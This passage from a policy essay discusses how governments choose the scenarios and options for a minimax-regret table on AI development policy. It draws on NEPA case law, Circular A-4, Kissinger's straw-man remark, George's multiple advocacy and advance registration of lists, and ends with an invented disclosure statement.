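The procedure holds the payoffs fixed, and an opponent may reject them. The table below therefore repeats the count over the 31 scenario sets, using the original menu and three versions of Severe. The changed payoffs come from two earlier cases, one where warnings come early enough for companies to react and one where tests miss most of the dangerous systems.

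| Version of Severe | Payoffs of Accelerate, Gated, Pause | Accelerate wins | Gated wins | Pause wins | Verdict with Severe and Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 30, 80 | 13 | 13 | 5 | Gated |
| Early warnings | 35, 50, 80 | 21 | 5 | 5 | Accelerate |
| Tests miss most dangers | 0, 10, 80 | 13 | 1 | 17 | Pause |

This objection is serious, because people who agree that both Severe and Rivalry belong on the list can still reach any of the three verdicts. Publishing the versions side by side does turn a vague quarrel about numbers into questions researchers can study, namely how early the warnings would come and how well the tests would work. But it covers only disputes that someone has raised, so if all the parties overrate the same policy, no version of the table will show it.

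### Selective quotation

Publishing more verdicts gives advocates more to quote. An acceleration campaigner could truthfully say that Accelerate wins 21 of 31 sets, without mentioning that Pause was off the menu. A campaigner for a pause could say that Pause wins 15 of 31, without mentioning Halt. Computers make this kind of selection easier, and *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) raises the concern that AI tools could produce large numbers of analyses from which researchers pick the result they want.

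An advocate who wants one favorable table can already make it in private and publish nothing else. If the full set of verdicts is public, an opponent can within minutes find the condition the advocate left out. This helps if opponents are paying attention and the audience hears from them. It helps less when a minister sees only a one-page briefing. The government should therefore print the condition next to every verdict, because "Accelerate wins if a pause is impossible and Rivalry is plausible" is harder to misuse than a bare count such as "21 of 31".

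### Concluding that nothing is known

A reader who learns that each policy wins under some assumptions may give up on the analysis or treat it as permission to do what they already wanted. *Agentic Path Maps* also notes that including many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recommends reporting the conditions under which a finding holds, weakens or reverses, instead of declaring it right or wrong. For the AI table, with the original payoffs, a minister could read this:

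- If dangerous systems might arrive fast and a rival might not slow down, choose Gated, provided that a pause is possible and a full halt is not.
- If a full halt is also possible, choose Pause.
- If a pause is impossible, choose Accelerate.
- If dangerous systems will not arrive fast, choose Accelerate in nearly every case.

That is a lot of information, and the minister can use it to decide which facts to ask about. The objection holds against a report that only lists 341 verdicts, but not against one written this way.

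Steegen and colleagues advise researchers to reserve judgment when they have no strong reason to prefer one analysis over another. A psychologist can do that and run a better study, but a government that delays its decision about AI lets companies keep developing it, which in practice means choosing something close to Accelerate. The report should therefore list waiting as an option with its own payoffs.

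Opponents of a policy can also use the procedure to delay it, by proposing scenario after scenario and demanding new calculations. Saltelli and Funtowicz accept that people could use audits as a pretext to obstruct regulation, and answer that governments should develop their models openly from the start. That only partly solves the problem, because openness also gives a determined opponent more to challenge. But once the payoffs are in a spreadsheet, adding a scenario takes minutes. Most of the delay would come from arguing over the new scenario's payoffs, and a deadline for proposals would limit that.

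## Rules and procedures for choosing scenarios and options

Even when analysts publish conclusions for many sets of scenarios, someone must still decide which scenarios and policy options to include. Governments have tried several ways of controlling that choice, mostly when planning dams, regulations and wars, and some have a long enough record to judge.

### A legal duty to consider alternatives

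The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires a US agency to study the alternatives before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Approving someone else's project counts as an action. The agency publishes the comparison in an environmental impact statement. It may still choose a harmful option as long as it has considered the reasonable alternatives.

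In 1989 the city of Marion, Illinois, asked the Army Corps of Engineers for permission to dam Sugar Creek and create a lake that would supply both the city and a neighboring rural water district. The Corps issued a permit after comparing the lake only with other single sources that could supply both. A federal judge canceled the permit, noting that there was no evidence that Marion was the only possible supplier for the district. The Corps then prepared a full impact statement, held a public hearing and received more than a thousand written comments, but it still compared only single sources. It issued the permit again in 1996.

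An appeals court threw out the second permit too. In *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, Cudahy (1997) wrote for the court that an agency must answer three questions in order: what the project is for, which alternatives are reasonable given that purpose, and how closely to study each one. An agency can therefore evade the law by choosing "a purpose so slender" that no competing alternative counts as reasonable. Marion and the district needed water, and a single new lake was only one way to supply it. The landowners who sued proposed a pipeline from Marion's treatment plant to an existing line seven miles away. Cudahy conceded that a single source was perhaps even probably the best solution, but he objected that the Corps had never checked whether it was.

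A ministry could do the same with the AI table. If it defines its purpose as keeping the country's lead in AI, it removes Pause without arguing against it, and Accelerate beats Gated by 30 to 50. If it defines its purpose as ruling out an AI catastrophe, it removes Accelerate instead, and Pause beats Gated by the same margin. A broader purpose, such as making AI benefit the public, keeps all three policies on the list.

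Cudahy's test doesn't depend on anyone's motives, which is a great advantage when outsiders can't see why an official left something out. The court presumed that the Corps had made an honest mistake and canceled the permit anyway. But eight years after applying, Marion still had neither a dam nor a decision against one, and the Corps had gone through the whole procedure without correcting the omission that the first judge pointed out.

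Judges also disagreed about how far to trust an applicant's account of its goals. In 1991 another appeals court allowed the aviation regulator to give the applicant's goals a good deal of weight when it approved an airport expansion in Toledo. Cudahy sided with the dissenting judge in that case, who wanted agencies to be somewhat skeptical of statements from a project's main beneficiary.

### What changed in 2023 and 2025

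The rules that the court applied in the Marion case required agencies to consider "all reasonable alternatives". Congress amended the law in 2023 to require "a reasonable range" of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need. The amended law also generally limits impact statements to 150 pages and their preparation to two years.

Another change in 2023 requires agencies to let a project's sponsor draft the impact statement under supervision, though the agency must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for it. Also since 2023, when an agency considers not going ahead with a project, its analysis must include any environmental harm that would result. This resembles regret, because it counts the harm from missing a project as well as the harm from approving a bad one.

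In 2025, the White House Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its rules on how agencies apply the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), shortly before the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, as Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) notes. Agencies now follow the law and their own procedures, so their standards for alternatives can differ.

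The main question in *Seven County* was whether the agency that approved an 88-mile railway in Utah also had to study the effects of related projects, such as the oil drilling the railway would encourage. The Court held that it did not. The justices also told lower courts not to micromanage an agency's choice of alternatives if it falls within a "broad zone of reasonableness", according to Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*. A court does not always have to set aside an approval while the agency corrects a flawed environmental impact statement, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points out, though in the Marion case the court canceled the permit.

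The Supreme Court didn't rule on agencies that define a project's purpose too narrowly, and the law firm Pillsbury says courts can still check whether an agency considered feasible alternatives. A group like Marion's landowners could therefore still sue, but would find it harder to win. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that welcomed the ruling, notes that the Supreme Court has never decided a case in favor of a NEPA challenger. Lower courts enforced the duty to consider alternatives, and they now have less room to do so.

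The law covers a federal permit for a data center but not the decision about how fast companies may develop AI. A similar law for AI policy would also need to cover decisions not to act. Letting companies continue requires no permit or new rule, so if the law covered only government action, advocates of restriction would have to justify their list of options but advocates of acceleration would not.

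### A stricter option and a looser one

Since 1993, US agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, oversees this work and issues the guidance, Robinson explains. The 2003 version of the main guidance document, Circular A-4, says agencies should generally analyze at least three options: the one they prefer, a stricter one and a looser one. The Biden administration replaced that version in November 2023, but the Trump administration reinstated it early in 2025.

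An agency can follow this guidance and still learn little about whether its preferred option is the best one. Suppose a ministry wants AI companies to report accidents within 15 days. It could list one hour as the stricter option and one year as the looser one. An hour is too short to investigate an accident, and a report a year later is nearly useless, so 15 days would look best. Comparing it with three days and 30 days might show that one of those is better.

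In the AI table, an official who prefers Gated needs to list a stricter option beside it. Gated wins if that option is a permanent pause, but an international pause of a few months would itself win.

Under Circular A-4, agencies normally compare options by benefits minus costs, so a weak alternative does harm only if it takes the place of a better one. Under minimax regret, including an option that loses can also change how the others rank, as including Halt did.

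The economists Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley examined 74 analyses of health, safety and environmental rules from 1982 to 1999, before the three-option guidance, and found that many lacked basic information on alternatives. There seems to be no study of whether the guidance led agencies to choose different rules. The budget office can send a weak analysis back, which gives the guidance some force, but its staff answer to the same president as the agency does.

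### Where the Kissinger remark comes from

Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, gave the best-known description of this trick in his memoir *White House Years* (1979). Time printed the passage in *Crisis and Confrontation*. Kissinger wrote that a typical department, if forced to offer a choice, presents "two absurd alternatives as straw men" on either side of the policy it wants, and that a president who knew nothing could therefore satisfy his departments by always picking Option Two.

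Kissinger meant the remark seriously, though people often repeat it as a joke. He thought departments narrow a president's choices because they exist to develop a preferred policy. He had a stake in this view, since the remedy under Nixon was to run the studies of options through Kissinger's own staff.

The complaint also predates the memoir. In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George noted that several writers had already described the "straw man" trick, one of them in an article about Kissinger's staff.

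One case from that period suggests that forcing an option onto the agenda can matter. The scholar I. M. Destler credited the White House's study orders with an important part in Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Giving them up was a well-known option, and hardly anyone outside one branch of the Army wanted to keep them. But the question had never reached a president, because neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense would accept the political damage of recommending a change. This is a single case, and the interpretation is Destler's.

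### Advisers who argue for rival options

George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that leaders use the disagreements among their advisers instead of suppressing them. Under his scheme, which he called *multiple advocacy*, the leader has three duties:

1. Make sure that someone argues for each policy worth considering.
2. Make up for differences in the advocates' resources, so that a small office can compete with a large one.
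3. Watch for breakdowns in the process and correct them before they affect the decision.

George described nine kinds of breakdown, drawn from cases where the United States had to decide whether to make a commitment, intervene or escalate. He wanted a single official, the president's national security adviser, to manage the process as its *custodian*. The custodian should not also give policy advice, defend existing policy in public, protect the president's power or carry out decisions, since each job would give him a stake in the outcome. This separation is probably the most useful part of the scheme for a regret table, because whoever keeps the lists of scenarios and options should have no preferred verdict.

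George distinguished real advocates from devil's advocates, who argue a case assigned to them. He cited an account of how officials had "domesticated" the dissenters on Vietnam. People can listen to an official doubter, feel that they have considered the other side, and continue as before. Sincere dissenters can fare worse. After Vice President Hubert Humphrey argued against bombing North Vietnam in February 1965, the White House reportedly shut him out of its inner discussions for some months.

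Good arguments also need good information. George found the Eisenhower administration's 1954 debate over intervening in Indochina unusually vigorous, but judged that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for what they said. He also admitted that his evidence came from one special class of foreign policy decisions. He thought laboratory studies of group problem-solving were broadly consistent with his view but too simple to apply directly to governments.

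Moens, in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, tested the scheme on four decisions from the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency, which came close to following it. He found the basic principles sound, with one serious gap. When the advisers already agreed, the process produced no range of options. The custodian could then improve matters by joining the debate, which George's rule forbids. Moens concluded that a president has to appoint advisers who disagree.

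The same gap could occur in AI policy if every adviser expects extraordinary progress soon and nobody argues for including the Modest scenario. The remedy is to appoint someone who really thinks AI will be an ordinary technology, since a person assigned to play the skeptic is easier to ignore.

### Letting opponents add to the table

Multiple advocacy gives each option a supporter. A regret table also requires someone to find the future in which each option fails, and an option's opponents have the most reason to look for it. Under one possible rule, supporters would describe their own policy and opponents would propose the futures in which to test it.

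Suppose supporters of a pause submit the international pause of a few months, and it wins on the original five futures. Opponents then nominate versions of Severe and Rivalry in which other countries evade the pause, and Gated wins. The comparison now includes both the pause that supporters wanted considered and the cheating that opponents were worried about, and neither side had to accept the other's assumptions in advance.

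As the counts of verdicts showed, each side may nominate the most extreme future it can think of. It would help to borrow a rule from jury selection, in which each side nominates two futures and the other side strikes out one of them. For example, restriction advocates might nominate Severe and the escape from human control, while acceleration advocates nominate Rivalry and a rival's permanent lead. Easy, Modest and Correctable would stay in the set, and the three original options would not change.

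| | Restriction side strikes the permanent lead | Restriction side strikes Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceleration side strikes the escape** | Gated | Accelerate |
| **Acceleration side strikes Severe** | Pause | Gated |

Each side does better by striking the other's more extreme future, whatever the other side does. If both sides realize this, Severe and Rivalry remain and Gated wins. A side can cheat by nominating the same extreme future twice under different names, so the custodian would have to reject duplicates. The rule also assumes two organized sides, and people who belong to neither could not nominate any futures.

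No government seems to have tried this with a regret table, so there is no direct evidence that it reduces steering. The nearest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and had them look for the sources of their disagreement. They identified some questions whose answers would matter to both sides, but neither side moved much towards the other's estimate. The remaining disagreement is less of a problem for minimax regret, because the two sides need to agree only on which futures to include.

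Popper's *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (2022) proposes using Robust Decision Making, the method Mengesha recommends for AI policy, in military and foreign policy. Analysts would include the assumptions of all sides, then ask what someone would have to believe to prefer one policy to another. Popper works at the RAND Corporation, the research institute that developed the method, and he acknowledges that US national security has no complete example of its use. He also warns that advocates can manipulate a process by adding redundant data and model runs until other views go unheard. A limit on nominations would make that harder.

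### Involving the people affected

In the Marion case, landowners with property to lose proposed the pipeline, an alternative that neither the city nor the Corps had a reason to look for. AI policy also affects people who seldom advise ministries, such as workers whose jobs may change, patients waiting for treatments, and citizens of countries with no large AI companies. Some of them might propose options missing from both camps' lists, such as paying for retraining or sharing access to medical AI.

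Inviting comments isn't enough to make officials use them. The Corps received more than a thousand comments and kept its list of single sources. Groups also differ in how well they can take part, since a company can pay analysts to build a scenario and a patients' group usually can't. George's second duty suggests paying for the weaker group's analysis. The Marion case shows that affected people can find a missing option, but it took a lawsuit to make anyone consider it.

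### Fixing the lists before calculating

An analyst who fixes the scenarios and options before computing any regret can't drop one because of its effect on the result. The best evidence for this kind of rule comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-treatment trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same years, including the standard treatments that new ones were compared with, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

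A policy analyst has more freedom to slant a comparison than a medical researcher, because she can often guess the result before computing it. For example, anyone who has seen the AI table knows that leaving out the Severe scenario helps the Accelerate option. Fixing the list of scenarios and options in advance therefore stops people from adjusting it after they see the result, but not from choosing a slanted list at the start.

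A fixed list can also preserve a mistake. Popper describes how the US armed services negotiate and approve a set of planning scenarios. The process is demanding, and everyone is relieved when it ends. Nobody then wants to add another scenario, because it might make one service's programs look bad and start a quarrel. As a result, the approved set leaves out uncertainties that scenario planning should bring out.

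The custodian should therefore set a date for reopening the lists of scenarios and options. Anyone could propose a change at that point, and the analyst would publish the verdict with and without that change.

### A disclosure statement

Most AI policy papers come from institutes and companies that no custodian supervises. They could still print a short statement about how they chose what to compare. This invented example uses the AI table:

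> Four members of our staff chose the scenarios and options in March, before we scored any of them. We invited two groups that usually disagree with us to add to both lists, and one did. We rejected two proposals, an option and a scenario. The option was a full halt, which we left out because no official we interviewed thought a government could withdraw systems already in use. Including it changes the verdict from Gated to Pause. The scenario was a rival's permanent lead, which we left out because we found no convincing account of how a lead would last. Including it changes the verdict from Gated to Accelerate. We changed no scenario, option or payoff after seeing the results. A foundation that campaigns for limits on AI paid for this work and read a draft, but asked for no changes.

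The second paragraph is the most useful because readers can check it by rerunning the table. They have to take the rest largely on trust, though a dated copy of the lists on a public website would help confirm the first and last paragraphs. The statement also covers only proposals the institute considered, so an institute that never thought of Halt could truthfully say it had rejected nothing.

Naming the funder may even backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high. When the advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Opponents can read and answer a policy paper, unlike the advice in the experiment. But a reader who learns that a campaign group paid for a paper still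 doesn't know which scenario is missing, while the list of rejected proposals gives some candidates.
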